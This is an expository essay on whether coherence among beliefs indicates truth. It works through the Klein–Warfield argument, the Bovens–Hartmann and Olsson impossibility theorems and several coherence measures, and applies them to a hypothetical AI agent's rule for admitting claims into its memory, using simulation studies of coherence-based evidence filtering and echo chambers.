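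### Better fit with a lower joint probability

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield started the debate in 1994 by arguing that making a set of beliefs more coherent can lower the probability that all of them are true. Adding a claim that explains the others often makes a set more coherent. But the larger set contains more claims, so the probability that they are all true is lower unless the new claim was already certain or followed from the rest.

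In their example, a detective has strong evidence against a Mr Dunnit but also a credible alibi witness, and then discovers that Dunnit has an identical twin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler example, in which Jane says that Tweety is a bird and Carl says that Tweety cannot fly. The two claims fit together badly until Rick says that Tweety is a penguin.

Suppose that Tweety is one of 1,000 animals, each equally likely.

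| Kind of animal | Number | Weight after Jane's and Carl's reports | Weight after Rick's report as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penguins | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Other flightless birds | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Birds that fly | 480 | 48 | 4.8 |
| Flightless animals that are not birds | 480 | 48 | 4.8 |
| Flying animals that are not birds | 20 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Total | 1,000 | 116.2 | 20.62 |

Klein and Warfield's argument requires only the "Number" column. Half the animals are birds and half cannot fly, but only 20 are flightless birds, so Shogenji's measure for the first two claims is 0.02 / 0.25 = 0.08. Adding the third claim raises the measure to 0.01 / (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01) = 4, but lowers the probability that all the claims are true from 2% to 1%.

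Luc Bovens and Olsson replied in 2002 that these are the wrong probabilities, because they leave out the evidence of Jane, Carl and Rick's reports. The last two columns include it, assuming that each person is ten times as likely to make the report if it is true as if it is false. Each claim that is false of an animal then divides its weight by ten. After two reports, the flightless birds have a weight of 20 out of 116.2, so the probability that both claims are true is 17%. After three, the penguins have 10 out of 20.62, so the probability that all three are true is 48%. The larger and more coherent set is now much more probable than the smaller one was.

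This defeats Klein and Warfield's argument but doesn't show that coherence leads to truth. If each report is only 1.25 times as likely when its claim is true as when it is false, the same calculation gives a probability of 2.5% for the two claims and 1.6% for the three. Shogenji's measure doesn't depend on the sources, so it still rises from 0.08 to 4, but this time the probability falls.

The Tweety case is also a problem for the Olsson–Glass measure, which divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is. Adding a claim can never raise the first probability or lower the second, so it can never increase the measured coherence. Adding "Tweety is a penguin" lowers it from 0.020 to 0.010, even though that claim removes the tension between the other two. Hartmann and Trpin report that most philosophers abandoned the measure because of such cases, though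 Olsson still defends it as a measure of agreement.

### What "truth-conducive, other things equal" means

After this exchange, the question became whether *any* measure could work under favourable conditions. The theorems compare two sets of reported claims under the following rules:

1. The probability of a set is the probability that all its claims are true, given that all the reports have arrived.
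2. Each report is credible on its own, meaning that it raises the probability of its claim.
3. The reports are conditionally independent. Each depends only on whether its own claim is true, and not on the other claims or reports.
4. The sources for one set are as reliable as the sources for the other.

A measure is truth-conducive, other things equal, if under these rules a more coherent set is always more probable than a less coherent one, so a single counterexample is enough to show that a measure is not truth-conducive. Without the fourth rule, an incoherent set could be more probable than a coherent one only because its sources were better, and such a case would not be evidence about coherence. The two theorems differ on whether anything else must be equal.

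### The Bovens–Hartmann theorem

Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, add a fifth rule that the two sets must have the same prior probability of being entirely true.

Suppose that $n$ sources each report one claim. Let $p$ be the chance that a source makes its report if the claim is true, $q$ the chance if it is false, and $x=q/p$, the inverse of the likelihood ratio. The sources are excellent when $x$ is near 0 and nearly worthless when it is near 1. Let $a_i$ be the prior probability that exactly $i$ of the claims are false.

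If exactly $i$ claims are false, the chance of receiving all $n$ reports is $p^{\,n-i}q^{\,i}$, because the reports are conditionally independent. Bayes's theorem then gives

$$P(\text{all true}\mid\text{all reports})=\frac{a_0\,p^{\,n}}{\sum_{i=0}^{n}a_i\,p^{\,n-i}q^{\,i}}=\frac{a_0}{a_0+a_1x+a_2x^2+\dots+a_nx^n}$$

where the last step divides top and bottom by $p^{\,n}$. The Tweety table used the same calculation with $x=0.1$.

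Now take two sets of three claims, $S$ and $S'$, each with a 10% prior probability of being entirely true.

| | All true ($a_0$) | One false ($a_1$) | Two false ($a_2$) | All false ($a_3$) | Posterior at x = 0.2 | Posterior at x = 0.5 | Posterior at x = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $S$ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 59.5% | 29.6% | 15.2% |
| $S'$ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 63.1% | 29.6% | 14.9% |

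$S'$ is more probable than $S$ when the sources are good, and less probable when they are poor. The denominator for $S$ minus the denominator for $S'$ is $0.1x(1-x)(1-2x)$, which is positive when $x$ is below one half and negative when it is above. This is because good sources rarely make two mistakes at once, so the main danger is that one claim is false, which is more likely in $S$. Poor sources can easily be wrong about two claims, and the prior probability that two claims are false is 40% in $S'$.

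A coherence measure has to rank the two sets without regard to $x$, so it is wrong for good sources if it ranks $S$ higher and wrong for poor ones if it ranks $S'$ higher. Suppose each claim is equally likely to be among the false ones. Shogenji's measure then gives $S$ 2.7 and $S'$ 2.0, the Olsson–Glass measure gives them 0.20 and 0.14, and the Hartmann–Trpin measure gives them 3.8 and 2.2. All three rank the sets wrongly when the sources are better. The argument also applies without a formula for coherence, since a language model that rates the coherence of a set of claims without information about their sources has to give one ranking for both cases.

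A counterexample needs at least three claims. With two claims and a fixed $a_0$, only $a_1$ is left to choose, because $a_2$ has to make up the rest. A lower $a_1$ then makes the pair more probable, whatever the sources are like. Bovens and Hartmann note that every existing measure also counts such a pair as more coherent, so the connection between coherence and truth holds for pairs with equal priors. They also show how to build counterexamples with more than three claims.

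The gaps in the table are small, at 3.6 percentage points for the good sources and 0.2 for the poor ones. The theorem shows that exceptions exist, but not how common or how large they are. It is compatible with weaker connections, such as Staffan Angere's finding from simulations that more coherent sets are usually more probable, or Roche's argument in *On the truth-conduciveness of coherence* that coherence implies some increase in the probability of truth.

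### Olsson's theorem

Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, reached a similar conclusion from the case that Lewis had in mind, two witnesses who make the same report. Each witness is either completely reliable, with probability $r$, or completely unreliable. A reliable witness reports the claim exactly when it is true. An unreliable one reports it with a probability equal to its prior, $h$, whether or not it is true. When both witnesses report the claim, its probability becomes

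$$\frac{\left(h+r(1-h)\right)^2}{h+r^2(1-h)}$$

A low prior means the claim needs more evidence to become probable, but it also makes agreement stronger evidence, because unreliable witnesses would seldom both report something so improbable. Which effect is stronger depends on $r$.

| Prior probability of the claim | Shogenji's measure | Probability after both reports if r = 10% | Probability after both reports if r = 50% |
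|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 33% | 93% |
| 30% | 3.3 | 45% | 89% |

The proof uses the fact that, as the prior $h$ rises from 0 to 1, the final probability first falls and then rises, with its lowest point at $r/(1+r)$. When two witnesses report the same claim, a coherence measure can depend only on $h$. Suppose it gives different values to two priors below one half. If $r$ is small enough, the lowest point lies below both priors and the claim with the higher prior ends up more probable, but if $r$ is large enough, the lowest point lies above both and the claim with the lower prior ends up more probable. So whichever claim the measure rates as more coherent, the other ends up more probable for some value of $r$. Olsson then extends the argument to priors above one half.

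The proof rules out every measure except those that give all cases of this kind the same value. The Olsson–Glass measure is an exception because two identical claims always overlap completely, so every row of the table scores 1.

Olsson's theorem differs from Bovens and Hartmann's in three ways. It concerns two identical claims, while theirs needs at least three different ones. The witnesses' reliability is uncertain, and their agreement makes their reliability more probable, whereas $x$ is a fixed number in Bovens and Hartmann's proof. Olsson also lets the prior probability of the claims vary. He argues that the condition "other things being equal" does not cover the prior, because coherence itself may depend on it, as it does on Shogenji's measure.

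This last choice is the proof's weak point. If the priors had to be equal, every measure would give the two cases the same value and the proof would fail. Schippers (2015) also points out in *The Problem of Coherence and Truth Redux* that several philosophers want a measure to treat all sets of equivalent claims as maximally coherent, so they would welcome the result that Olsson presents as a serious drawback. The theorem is a serious problem for Shogenji's measure, but the Bovens–Hartmann theorem is more damaging for coherence in general.

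### Ties and sets that nobody can rank

Olsson found a gap in the rival proof. A measure could rate $S$ and $S'$ as equally coherent. If truth-conduciveness requires only that a *more* coherent set be more probable, a tie implies nothing about which set is more probable, so it cannot be wrong. Wouter Meijs and Igor Douven suggested in 2007 that a coherentist assign equal coherence to any two sets whose order of probability depends on the reliability of the sources.

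Whether a tie helps depends on the definition. Bovens and Hartmann require a set that is *at least* as coherent as another to be at least as probable. Tied sets must then be equally probable, but $S$ and $S'$ are equally probable only at $x=0.5$. The looser definition allows the tie, but that tie forces others. A third set, $S''$, with weights (0.1, 0.3, 0.15, 0.45), is less probable than $S'$ when $x$ is below two thirds and more probable when $x$ is above, so these two must also tie. $S$ must then tie with $S''$, even though $S$ is more probable at every value of $x$ between 0 and 1. The measure therefore avoids mistakes by assigning equal coherence to two sets whose order of probability does not depend on the sources.

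In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann prefer to give up the assumption that any two sets can be ranked by coherence. They identify coherence by its effect, as a property that increases confidence in reports from independent, partly reliable sources, other things being equal. On this approach one can rank $S$ above $S''$ and leave $S$ and $S'$ unranked. This is better than declaring a tie because it keeps the comparisons that hold for all sources. But an admission gate also has to act in the unranked cases, and the approach gives no rule for them. Olsson adds that it falls well short of what Lewis wanted, which was for high coherence to make truth highly probable no matter how slightly reliable the sources were.

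### Changing what has to be equal

Shogenji argued in 1999 that a fair comparison requires sets with the same total individual strength, which he defined as the product of the probabilities of the separate claims. Jonah Schupbach later defended a similar condition. Under Shogenji's condition, his measure is truth-conducive if one ignores the reports, as Klein and Warfield did, but only trivially. The measure is the joint probability divided by the product of the separate probabilities, so when that product is fixed, a higher joint probability always gives a higher score. Schippers shows that none of the other measures he examined is truth-conducive even under these conditions.

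The condition also fails once the reports count as evidence. Suppose there are two sets of three claims, each claim has a probability of 40%, and the falsehoods are spread evenly over the claims.

| Weights | Shogenji's measure | Posterior at x = 0.2 | Posterior at x = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1) | 1.56 | 67% | 15% |
| (0.12, 0.35, 0.14, 0.39) | 1.88 | 60% | 17% |

The second set is more coherent by Shogenji's measure and has the same individual strength, but with good sources it is less probable.

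One could require the sets being compared to have the same joint prior and the same probability for each claim. This works for sets of three claims, because the only remaining freedom is to move probability from "two false" to "one false" and "all false" in equal parts, or back again. The difference between the denominators is then a multiple of $x(1-x)^2$, which never changes sign. But the problem returns with four claims. With weights (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25, 0.1, 0.45, 0.1), every claim can have a probability of 45% in both sets, and the order still reverses at $x=0.5$. Equal joint priors were enough for pairs, and adding equal individual probabilities is enough for triples, so each extra condition extends the result by only one claim, while a belief store has thousands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns of the opposite danger, that with enough conditions coherence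 becomes truth-conducive by definition.

### Independence, content and causes

Huemer attacked two other premises. One was conditional independence, which he wanted to replace with the weaker condition that the two coin-tossing drivers satisfied. This does not help against Olsson's theorem, because credible, conditionally independent witnesses also satisfy the weaker condition. Every counterexample in the proof therefore remains a counterexample. To avoid the theorem, Huemer would need a condition that excludes ordinary independent witnesses, and it is hard to think of a reason for one.

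He also questioned the Content Determination Thesis. Rejecting it would work, since a measure that took account of the sources could prefer $S'$ when they are good and $S$ when they are poor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this gives up the idea that coherence is a matter of what the reports say. Such a measure would also have no practical use, because anyone who knew the sources well enough to calculate it could calculate the posterior directly.

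According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lydia McGrew (2016) holds that the important question is whether the pieces of *evidence* cohere in support of some hypothesis, which need not be the conjunction of everything reported. If the evidence taken together raises the probability of the hypothesis, and every piece contributes, then the evidence is coherent for that hypothesis and confirms it. This is true almost by definition and doesn't contradict the theorems. It is still good advice for a gate, which is usually meant to determine whether the north bridge is closed rather than whether six messages are all correct in every detail.

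Gregory Wheeler and Richard Scheines likewise moved from truth to confirmation, and brought in the causes of the evidence. An identity from probability theory shows why causes matter. For a hypothesis $H$ and two pieces of evidence,

$$\frac{P(H\mid E_1,E_2)}{P(H)}=\frac{P(E_1\mid H)}{P(E_1)}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid H)}{P(E_2)}\times\frac{C_S(E_1,E_2\mid H)}{C_S(E_1,E_2)}$$

where $C_S(E_1,E_2\mid H)$ is Shogenji's measure calculated on the assumption that $H$ is true. Take again the drivers who report a closure on 60% of the days when the bridge is closed and 20% of the days when it is open. Each of the first two factors is 2.5. If the drivers are independent, their reports have a coherence of 1.25, and of 1 once we assume that the bridge is closed. The product is 5, so the two reports make a closure five times as probable. If the second driver copies the first, the coherence of the reports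 is much higher, at 4.17, but it is still 1.67 when we assume a closure. The product is only 2.5, the same as for a single report.

So the more coherent pair of reports is the weaker evidence. Agreement supports the hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis explains the agreement. Taking this into account doesn't contradict the theorems, which assume independent sources, but it is more useful than a measure based only on the claims. The approach is also limited, since Schippers finds that Wheeler and Scheines's results do not hold for every coherence measure.

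### A store and the same store with one more claim

The counterexamples in both theorems compare separately constructed cases. An admission gate compares a store with the same store plus one claim, so the theorems do not apply to it directly. This comparison avoids some of the problems they describe but introduces others.

The probability that the whole set is true is the wrong thing for a gate to maximise. In the Tweety case, the increase from 17% to 48% compared the agent's position before and after Rick spoke. But the agent has already heard Rick when the gate evaluates his claim, and declining to store the claim does not undo that. Given all three reports, the probability that Tweety is a flightless bird is 11 / 20.62, or 53%, and the probability that Tweety is also a penguin is 48%. On the same evidence, adding a claim to a set can never make the set more probable, so a gate that maximised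 this probability would keep its store empty.

Comparing the coherence of the two stores gives results that depend heavily on the measure. The Olsson–Glass measure can only stay the same or fall, so a gate that refused any reduction would turn away almost everything new. (The corresponding rule for Thagard's score would admit everything.) With Shogenji's measure, most of the terms cancel:

$$\frac{C_S(\text{store and }A)}{C_S(\text{store})}=\frac{P(A\mid\text{every stored claim is true})}{P(A)}$$

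Coherence increases exactly when the stored claims make the candidate more probable, which is the store-support test. The size of the increase is a poor guide to whether the candidate is true, because it tends to be larger for claims that were improbable to begin with. Suppose the store raises the probability of "a barge has hit the north bridge" from 0.1% to 2%, and of "the ring road is busy" from 60% to 90%. Adding the first claim multiplies the store's coherence by 20, while adding the second multiplies it by 1.5. After a report with a likelihood ratio of 3 for each claim, the probability of the barge collision is about 6% and that of the busy ring road is about 96%.

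A candidate may also increase coherence while making a claim already in the store less probable. Suppose the store contains the claims that there is a flood and that the bridge is closed, and the candidate is "the flood pumps are running". On flood days, the pumps run 50% of the time when the bridge closes and 90% of the time when it stays open. On other days they run 1% of the time. Adding the candidate raises Shogenji's measure from 4 to about 24, because the pumps run far more often on flood days. But the probability that the bridge closes on a flood day falls from 40% to 27% when the pumps are running. Schippers found that none of the existing measures guarantees that a particular belief becomes more probable when the set around it becomes more coherent. A gate that admits the pump claim should therefore also re-evaluate the bridge claim.

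There is one result in the gate's favour. Bovens and Hartmann also consider a single new claim and define its coherence, $c$, as its probability given the background beliefs. After a report, the probability of the claim is

$$\frac{c}{c+x(1-c)}$$

For any fixed $x$ above 0, this increases with $c$, so a claim that fits better is always more probable, and no impossibility arises. The formula is Bayes's theorem with $c$ as the prior.

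But it assumes the background beliefs are true, so a stored guess about the flood would count as fact. It also needs a value for $x$. On a flood day, when $c=0.4$ for a closed bridge, the closure is 98.5% probable after a report from a camera with $x=0.01$, but only 45% probable after a message from a source with $x=0.8$.

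## Rejecting evidence that lowers coherence

If the background beliefs are true, a claim that fits them badly is less likely to be true than one from an equally good source that fits them well. Philosophers have given good reasons for treating such incoherence as a warning. A gate could go further and refuse any claim that would make the store less coherent, but simulations suggest that this works well only when errors are frequent and random and the existing beliefs are already fairly accurate.

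### Incoherence as a reason to look again

Olsson, who proved one of the theorems, still gives incoherence an important role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, signs of incoherence among our beliefs are often "a good reason for contemplating a revision". But incoherence doesn't show which belief to revise. If the delivery agent's store implies that the north bridge is closed and a driver reports crossing it, the mistake could be in the driver's report, in the claim that the bridge is closed, or in the claim about the flood that supported it. Rejecting the report at the gate assumes that the newest claim is the wrong one.

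Gilbert Harman's *Change in View* (1986) defends favouring existing beliefs. Trpin and Justin, in *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, use Harman's distinction between two theories of belief revision. On the foundations theory, a person should drop a belief when its support collapses. On the coherence theory, a person keeps existing beliefs by default and makes the smallest changes that preserve overall coherence. Suppose the agent stored "the hospital run takes forty minutes" because the bridge was closed. When the bridge reopens, the agent should drop the claim under the foundations theory, but under the coherence theory it may keep the claim until something conflicts with it. Harman thought the coherence theory was closer to how people reason, since they seldom keep track of their original reasons. An agent can easily record the source lineage of every claim, so it has less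 reason to keep claims that have lost their support.

Goldberg and Khalifa (2022) propose that a scientist's belief is unjustified, at least at first sight, if it conflicts with justified claims in the scientific community, even if the scientist has never considered those claims. This is a better standard than fit with one's own beliefs, because the community's claims must themselves be justified. Nothing guarantees that the claims in an agent's store are justified, so a designer who wanted to apply this standard would have to supply a separate body of well-checked claims.

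### How much the warning is worth

Angere (2007), in *The defeasible nature of coherentist justification*, argued that coherence can indicate probability without being an infallible guide to it. In computer simulations, the more coherent of two sets of claims was usually the more probable, for almost every established measure of coherence. Angere (2008), in *Coherence as a heuristic*, compared the measures as rules of thumb for someone with only partial knowledge of the relevant probabilities. With very little knowledge, they all did about equally well, and so did the prior probability of the set. In that situation, a gate would gain little by calculating coherence instead of prior probability. The simulation results also describe only the cases that were generated, and someone who writes false claims to match an agent's store can make the exceptions common.

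Roche argued in 2013 that coherence always raises the probability of a belief to some extent, provided we know nothing about the believer except that they hold it. The argument runs as follows:

1. If the belief is true, it is more likely that *all* the person's beliefs are true.
2. Beliefs that are all true must be consistent, so the truth of the belief makes consistency more likely.
3. Only a consistent system can be coherent, so the truth of the belief also makes coherence more likely.
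4. Probabilistic support runs in both directions, so coherence makes the belief more likely to be true, and a lack of coherence makes it less likely.

Steps 2 and 3 need extra assumptions, because A can support B, and B can support C, without A supporting C. Learning that a card is a heart makes it more likely to be red, and learning that a card is red makes it more likely to be a diamond, but a heart is never a diamond. For step 3, Roche assumes that consistent systems are at least as likely to be coherent when the belief is true as they are in general. This seems reasonable if we know nothing else, but it would be false in a field where invented stories are more coherent than the facts.

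To show that the assumptions are compatible, Roche gives an example with made-up probabilities. They also show how weak the warning can be.

| What we learn about the person's beliefs | Probability that the belief is true |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% |
| They are coherent | 50% |
| They are not coherent | 26% |
| They are consistent | 50% |
| They are inconsistent | 20% |

Only 10% of belief systems in this example are coherent, so learning that a system is not coherent barely changes the probability. The same is probably true of large belief stores. Inconsistency is rarer here than incoherence and is a stronger warning sign.

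Roche warns coherentists not to take much comfort from the result. Many other properties raise the probability of a belief in the same way, such as having a consistent system with a prime number of beliefs. The probability may also still be below one half after the increase. And we normally know more about a believer than the argument assumes. An agent's designer, for instance, may know how often the agent's sources have been wrong.

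### Two surprising measurements

Physicists have correctly treated poor fit with established theory as a sign of error. In 2011, the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos, very light subatomic particles, had travelled faster than light from CERN to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy. The result was well above the usual statistical threshold for a discovery, but it contradicted relativity, and many physicists suspected an error. Investigators eventually traced it to a faulty fibre-optic connection. In *Coherence-Based Evidence Filtering*, Justin and Trpin contrast this case with the 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson, which physicists readily accepted on weaker statistical evidence because it matched the predictions of their standard theory.

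Robert Millikan's 1913 measurement of the electron's charge was slightly wrong because he used an incorrect value for the viscosity of air. Later experimenters often measured the charge more accurately. But according to Trpin and Justin, who draw on Richard Feynman's account, physicists played down results that differed from Millikan's or dismissed them as outliers. It took decades to settle on the right value.

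Suspicion was reasonable in both cases, at least at first. But a great many independent experiments supported relativity, while the expected value of the charge depended heavily on one. Physicists also kept investigating the neutrino result until they knew what had gone wrong. In the electron case, they set results aside just because those results disagreed with the expected value.

### The principle of total evidence

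The principle of total evidence requires anyone estimating a probability to take all the available evidence into account. Rudolf Carnap defended it in 1947. I. J. Good argued in 1967 that a person who can use a piece of evidence without giving anything up, and will use it correctly, should never expect using it to make their decisions worse. An AI system that rejects evidence because it would lower coherence appears to violate the principle.

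An agent can follow the principle and still doubt what it is told. Suppose one bridge camera in twenty is broken. A working camera is always right, and a broken one shows a closed bridge half the time, whether or not the bridge is closed. On a flood day, when the chance of a closure is 40%, a camera that shows the north bridge closed is very probably working, and the probability of a closure rises to 96%. If the agent's other beliefs instead put the chance of a closure at only 0.1%, the same picture makes it 96% likely that the camera is broken, and the bridge is still probably open. Trpin and Justin call a drop in coherence "higher-order evidence", which is evidence about the quality of other evidence. In this example, an ordinary probability calculation already takes that evidence into account.

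But the camera picture also raised the probability of a closure from 0.1% to almost 4%, which matters if more pictures arrive. The table assumes that the cameras break independently.

| Cameras that show the bridge closed | Probability of a closure, using all of them | Probability of a closure, if the agent forgets each picture it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| One | 3.8% | 3.8%, then back to 0.1% |
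| Two | 60% | 3.8%, then back to 0.1% |
| Three | 98% | 3.8%, then back to 0.1% |

After one picture, an agent that admits claims at 80% probability is right to reject the claim that the bridge is closed. But if it also forgets each picture, no number of cameras will convince it. It should keep a record that the camera showed a closed bridge, without yet believing that it is closed.

Trpin and Justin suggest that a coherence filter may not violate the principle, because noisy data arguably do not count as evidence. On this view, the filter helps determine what counts as evidence. This defence seems weak to me, because even when a reading is false, the fact that a camera produced it is evidence about both the bridge and the camera.

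They also mention Sikorski and Gebharter's argument that using all the available information can make conclusions less reliable when the sources depend on one another, as in forensic science. For example, a fingerprint examiner who has heard about a confession may be more likely to report a match. If a court then treats the confession and the match as separate evidence, it counts the confession twice. Similarly, if an agent's model uses the belief that the bridge is closed to caption an unclear camera image, the agent should not treat the caption as independent confirmation of that belief.

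### Testing a coherence filter

To find out when a filter helps, Trpin and Justin simulated agents that know which of four facts about a garden affect which others, but have to learn the probabilities. The sky is cloudy half the time. When it is cloudy, it rains 80% of the time and the sprinkler is on 10% of the time. When it is clear, it rains 20% of the time and the sprinkler is on 50% of the time. The grass is wet 90% of the time if it rains or the sprinkler is on, but not both, 99% of the time if both happen, and never if neither does.

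Each agent starts with beliefs that the researchers produce by randomly shifting the true probabilities, by up to 5 percentage points in the easiest setting and up to 40 in the hardest. Each round then has four steps:

1. The agent receives 100 observations, each recording whether it is cloudy, whether it is raining, whether the sprinkler is on and whether the grass is wet.
2. It works out which probabilities would make its observations most likely. If 41 of 50 cloudy observations include rain, for example, it estimates the chance of rain under cloud at 82%.
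3. A normal agent adopts the new probabilities. A filtering agent first finds the most probable combination of the four facts, such as cloud, rain, no sprinkler and wet grass, and calculates how coherent that combination is under the new probabilities. It compares this score with the score of the most probable combination under its old ones.
4. If the new score is lower, the filtering agent rejects the new observations and keeps its old beliefs. Otherwise it accepts the update.

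The researchers ran each setting 30 times for 50 rounds. They used three coherence measures (Shogenji, Olsson–Glass and Hartmann–Trpin), which gave very similar results.

They measured each agent's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities and the agent's. If $P(s)$ is the true probability of a combination of facts $s$, and $Q(s)$ is the probability the agent gives it, the divergence is

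$$D=\sum_s P(s)\log\frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}$$

The divergence is 0 when the agent's probabilities are exactly right and grows as the agent gives too little probability to things that often happen. If the true probability of "yes" on a yes-or-no question is 80%, an estimate of 70% gives a divergence of about 0.03 and an estimate of 55% gives about 0.14, using natural logarithms.

In some runs, each recorded fact had a fixed chance of being reversed. In others, each observation had a fixed chance of coming from a misleading source, which described a garden with different probabilities. The table gives the normal agent's error minus the filtering agent's, so a positive number means the filter helped.

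| Evidence | Starting beliefs off by up to 5 points | Starting beliefs off by up to 40 points |
|---|---|---|
| 30% random errors | +0.59 | +0.12 |
| 15% random errors | +0.24 | −0.05 |
| 5% random errors | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| 30% from a misleading source | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| 20% from a misleading source | −0.01 | −0.14 |
| 5% from a misleading source | −0.02 | −0.08 |

The filter helped a great deal when random errors were common and the agent already had accurate beliefs. It was harmful when the evidence was good and the agent's beliefs were inaccurate, which is when an agent has the most to learn. With a misleading source, it produced no measurable gain in any of the 48 settings.

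The pattern was the same after 500 rounds. In a larger network of eight facts, the gain from filtering random errors reached 1.43, and the loss with a misleading source reached 0.51. The filter did worse when agents received fewer observations in each round. With 15% random errors and accurate starting beliefs, for example, cutting observations from 100 to 20 reduced the gain from 0.24 to 0.04.

### Why random errors set off the filter

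Random errors make related facts look less related. If 30% of the recorded facts are wrong, an agent will see rain in about 55% of the observations marked cloudy and 45% of those marked clear, instead of 80% and 20%. This lowers coherence, which depends on how strongly the facts go together. By Shogenji's measure, the most probable combination in the real garden has a coherence of about 2.9, but an agent that took the noisy records at face value would calculate about 1.2. An agent that started with accurate beliefs would therefore correctly reject the update.

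This success does not count against the principle of total evidence, because the normal agent wrongly treated every record as accurate. Random errors of 30% shrink the gap between the two rain figures from 60 points to a little under 10. An agent that knew the error rate could correct for it and recover the true gap from enough noisy records. Good's argument applies to that kind of agent, which Trpin and Justin did not test.

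It is also unclear how much of the gain came from coherence. An agent with accurate starting beliefs could resist noise equally well by ignoring all new evidence. Trpin and Justin attribute the benefit to caution, and report that filtering agents with noisy evidence moved in the same direction as normal agents but more slowly. A useful control would be an agent that refused the same number of updates at random. Without that control, the results show that caution can help, but not that coherence is a good way to decide when to be cautious.

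The filter works badly with poor starting beliefs because it accepts an update only if the new beliefs are at least as coherent as the old ones. If an agent's beliefs make the world look more orderly than it is, the filter blocks any correction that would lower their coherence. Suppose an agent believes that it rains 95% of the time under cloud and 5% of the time under a clear sky. This exaggerates the connection between cloud and rain, and raises the coherence of the most probable combination to about 3.3. Perfectly accurate evidence would bring it back to 2.9, so the agent rejects the evidence. An agent that *underestimated* the connection could accept the same evidence.

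### Why a misleading source defeats it

When random errors are frequent, a filter can do well by rejecting most of the evidence, because all of it is unreliable in the same way. A misleading source produces a mix of accurate and biased observations, which the filter has to tell apart. Coherence is poorly suited to this because a biased account can be as coherent as an accurate one. Trpin and Justin found that the filter sometimes admitted biased evidence and rejected accurate evidence. In one run, a filtering agent moved steadily away from the truth while a normal agent in the same conditions moved toward it.

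In the earlier study, *Coherence-Based Evidence Filtering*, Justin and Trpin suggested that this happens because a misleading source can present a more coherent picture than the truth does. In the later study, they designed a misleading source whose most probable combination was the same as in the real garden but less coherent. The filter still failed, which ruled this out as the whole explanation.

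The losses in the later results may come more from rejecting good evidence than from accepting bad evidence. Averaged over the eight levels of starting accuracy, the loss from using the filter was about 0.05 when 5% of the evidence came from the misleading source, and about 0.04 when 30% did. We would expect the loss to grow with the share of misleading evidence if accepting it were the main problem. The losses are also similar to those with 5% random errors. The misleading source seems to have done the normal agent little harm, so the filter had little harm to prevent. A source that could seriously mislead the normal agent would have been a harder test for both.

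### When the mistaken beliefs come first

In *Coherentist Echo Chambers* (2025), Justin and Trpin gave their agents a much worse start. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes an epistemic bubble, whose members do not hear certain sources, from an echo chamber, whose members hear those sources but distrust them. Better information can break up a bubble but not an echo chamber. Justin and Trpin asked whether a coherence filter could unintentionally turn a bubble into an echo chamber.

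They simulated groups of ten agents in the same garden. Two, five or eight of the ten used the filter, and the agents shared their observations with some or all of the others. Every agent started with the beliefs of a misleading source, and at first all the observations came from that source. Its share fell by one percentage point each round, so every new observation was accurate from round 100 onward. The simulation ran to round 300.

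Agents without the filter reliably learned the true probabilities. The filtering agents changed little after round 100, although they had 200 rounds of accurate evidence. At the end, their average divergence from the truth was 0.35 to 0.48 with Shogenji's measure and 0.52 to 0.71 with the other two measures. They usually did somewhat better when all agents could share with each other.

Justin and Trpin acknowledge that they made the false picture more coherent than the truth on all three measures, an important limitation because it nearly guarantees the result. The filter never lets the coherence score fall, so an agent that starts with a higher score than the truth can never reach the true probabilities, however much evidence it receives. The simulation shows how far from the truth such agents stay, but not how often real agents would get stuck. Justin and Trpin defend the assumption by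 arguing that conspiracy theories often give neater explanations than the evidence does. They plan to test a less coherent false picture, and they present the model only as a possible explanation of echo chambers.

Another simulation suggests that coherence among existing beliefs can keep agents from adopting true ones, even when the truth is perfectly coherent. *Coherence and correspondence in the network dynamics of belief suites* (Grim, Modell and colleagues, 2017) models 50 agents, each with five beliefs represented as numbers from 0 to 9. An agent's beliefs are fully coherent when all five numbers are the same, and fully true when all five are 9. Agents copy a neighbour's number if it makes their own beliefs more coherent. For two of the five beliefs, they can also copy a neighbour's number because it is closer to the truth.

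The group's average truth score reached about 0.98 out of 1 when both processes ran from the start, but about 0.75 when the agents spent the first 100 rounds seeking only coherence. Agents that seek only coherence at first can get stuck. Suppose an agent has settled on 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 and then learns the truth about the last two numbers, giving 4, 4, 4, 9, 9. The differences between all pairs of its numbers add up to 30. Changing a third number to 9 would leave the total at 30, so the change brings no improvement and the agent keeps the 4. An agent that starts with an unsettled set, such as 3, 7, 5, 9, 9, can reduce its total from 32 to 28 by changing the 5 to a 9.

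The model is very abstract, and an agent can learn the truth only if a neighbour already has it. But the model separates the effect of timing from that of an unusually coherent falsehood. For a designer, it suggests that a coherence filter is most dangerous when the agent builds up a store from unchecked material before connecting to good sources.

### Forgetting the reasons against

A store with limited space also needs a rule for what to delete, and coherence can distort this choice in much the same way. Justin and Trpin describe a model by Daniel Singer and colleagues in which agents exchange reasons for and against a conclusion. An agent whose memory is full must forget one reason to keep another. Agents that manage their memory by coherence forget a reason that goes against the view their reasons support overall. Singer and colleagues argue that this is a rational way to use limited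 memory, but it leads the group to split into lasting opposing camps.

Suppose two delivery agents can each remember eight reasons about whether the north bridge is safe for heavy vans. One starts with five reasons in favour and three against, and the other with three in favour and five against. They then receive the same stream of equally strong reasons, half on each side. The first agent forgets a reason against each time it receives a new reason, so a new reason against leaves its balance unchanged and a new reason in favour moves the balance further in favour. After three new reasons in favour, it has eight in favour and none against. The second agent forgets reasons in favour instead, and ends up with eight against and none in favour.

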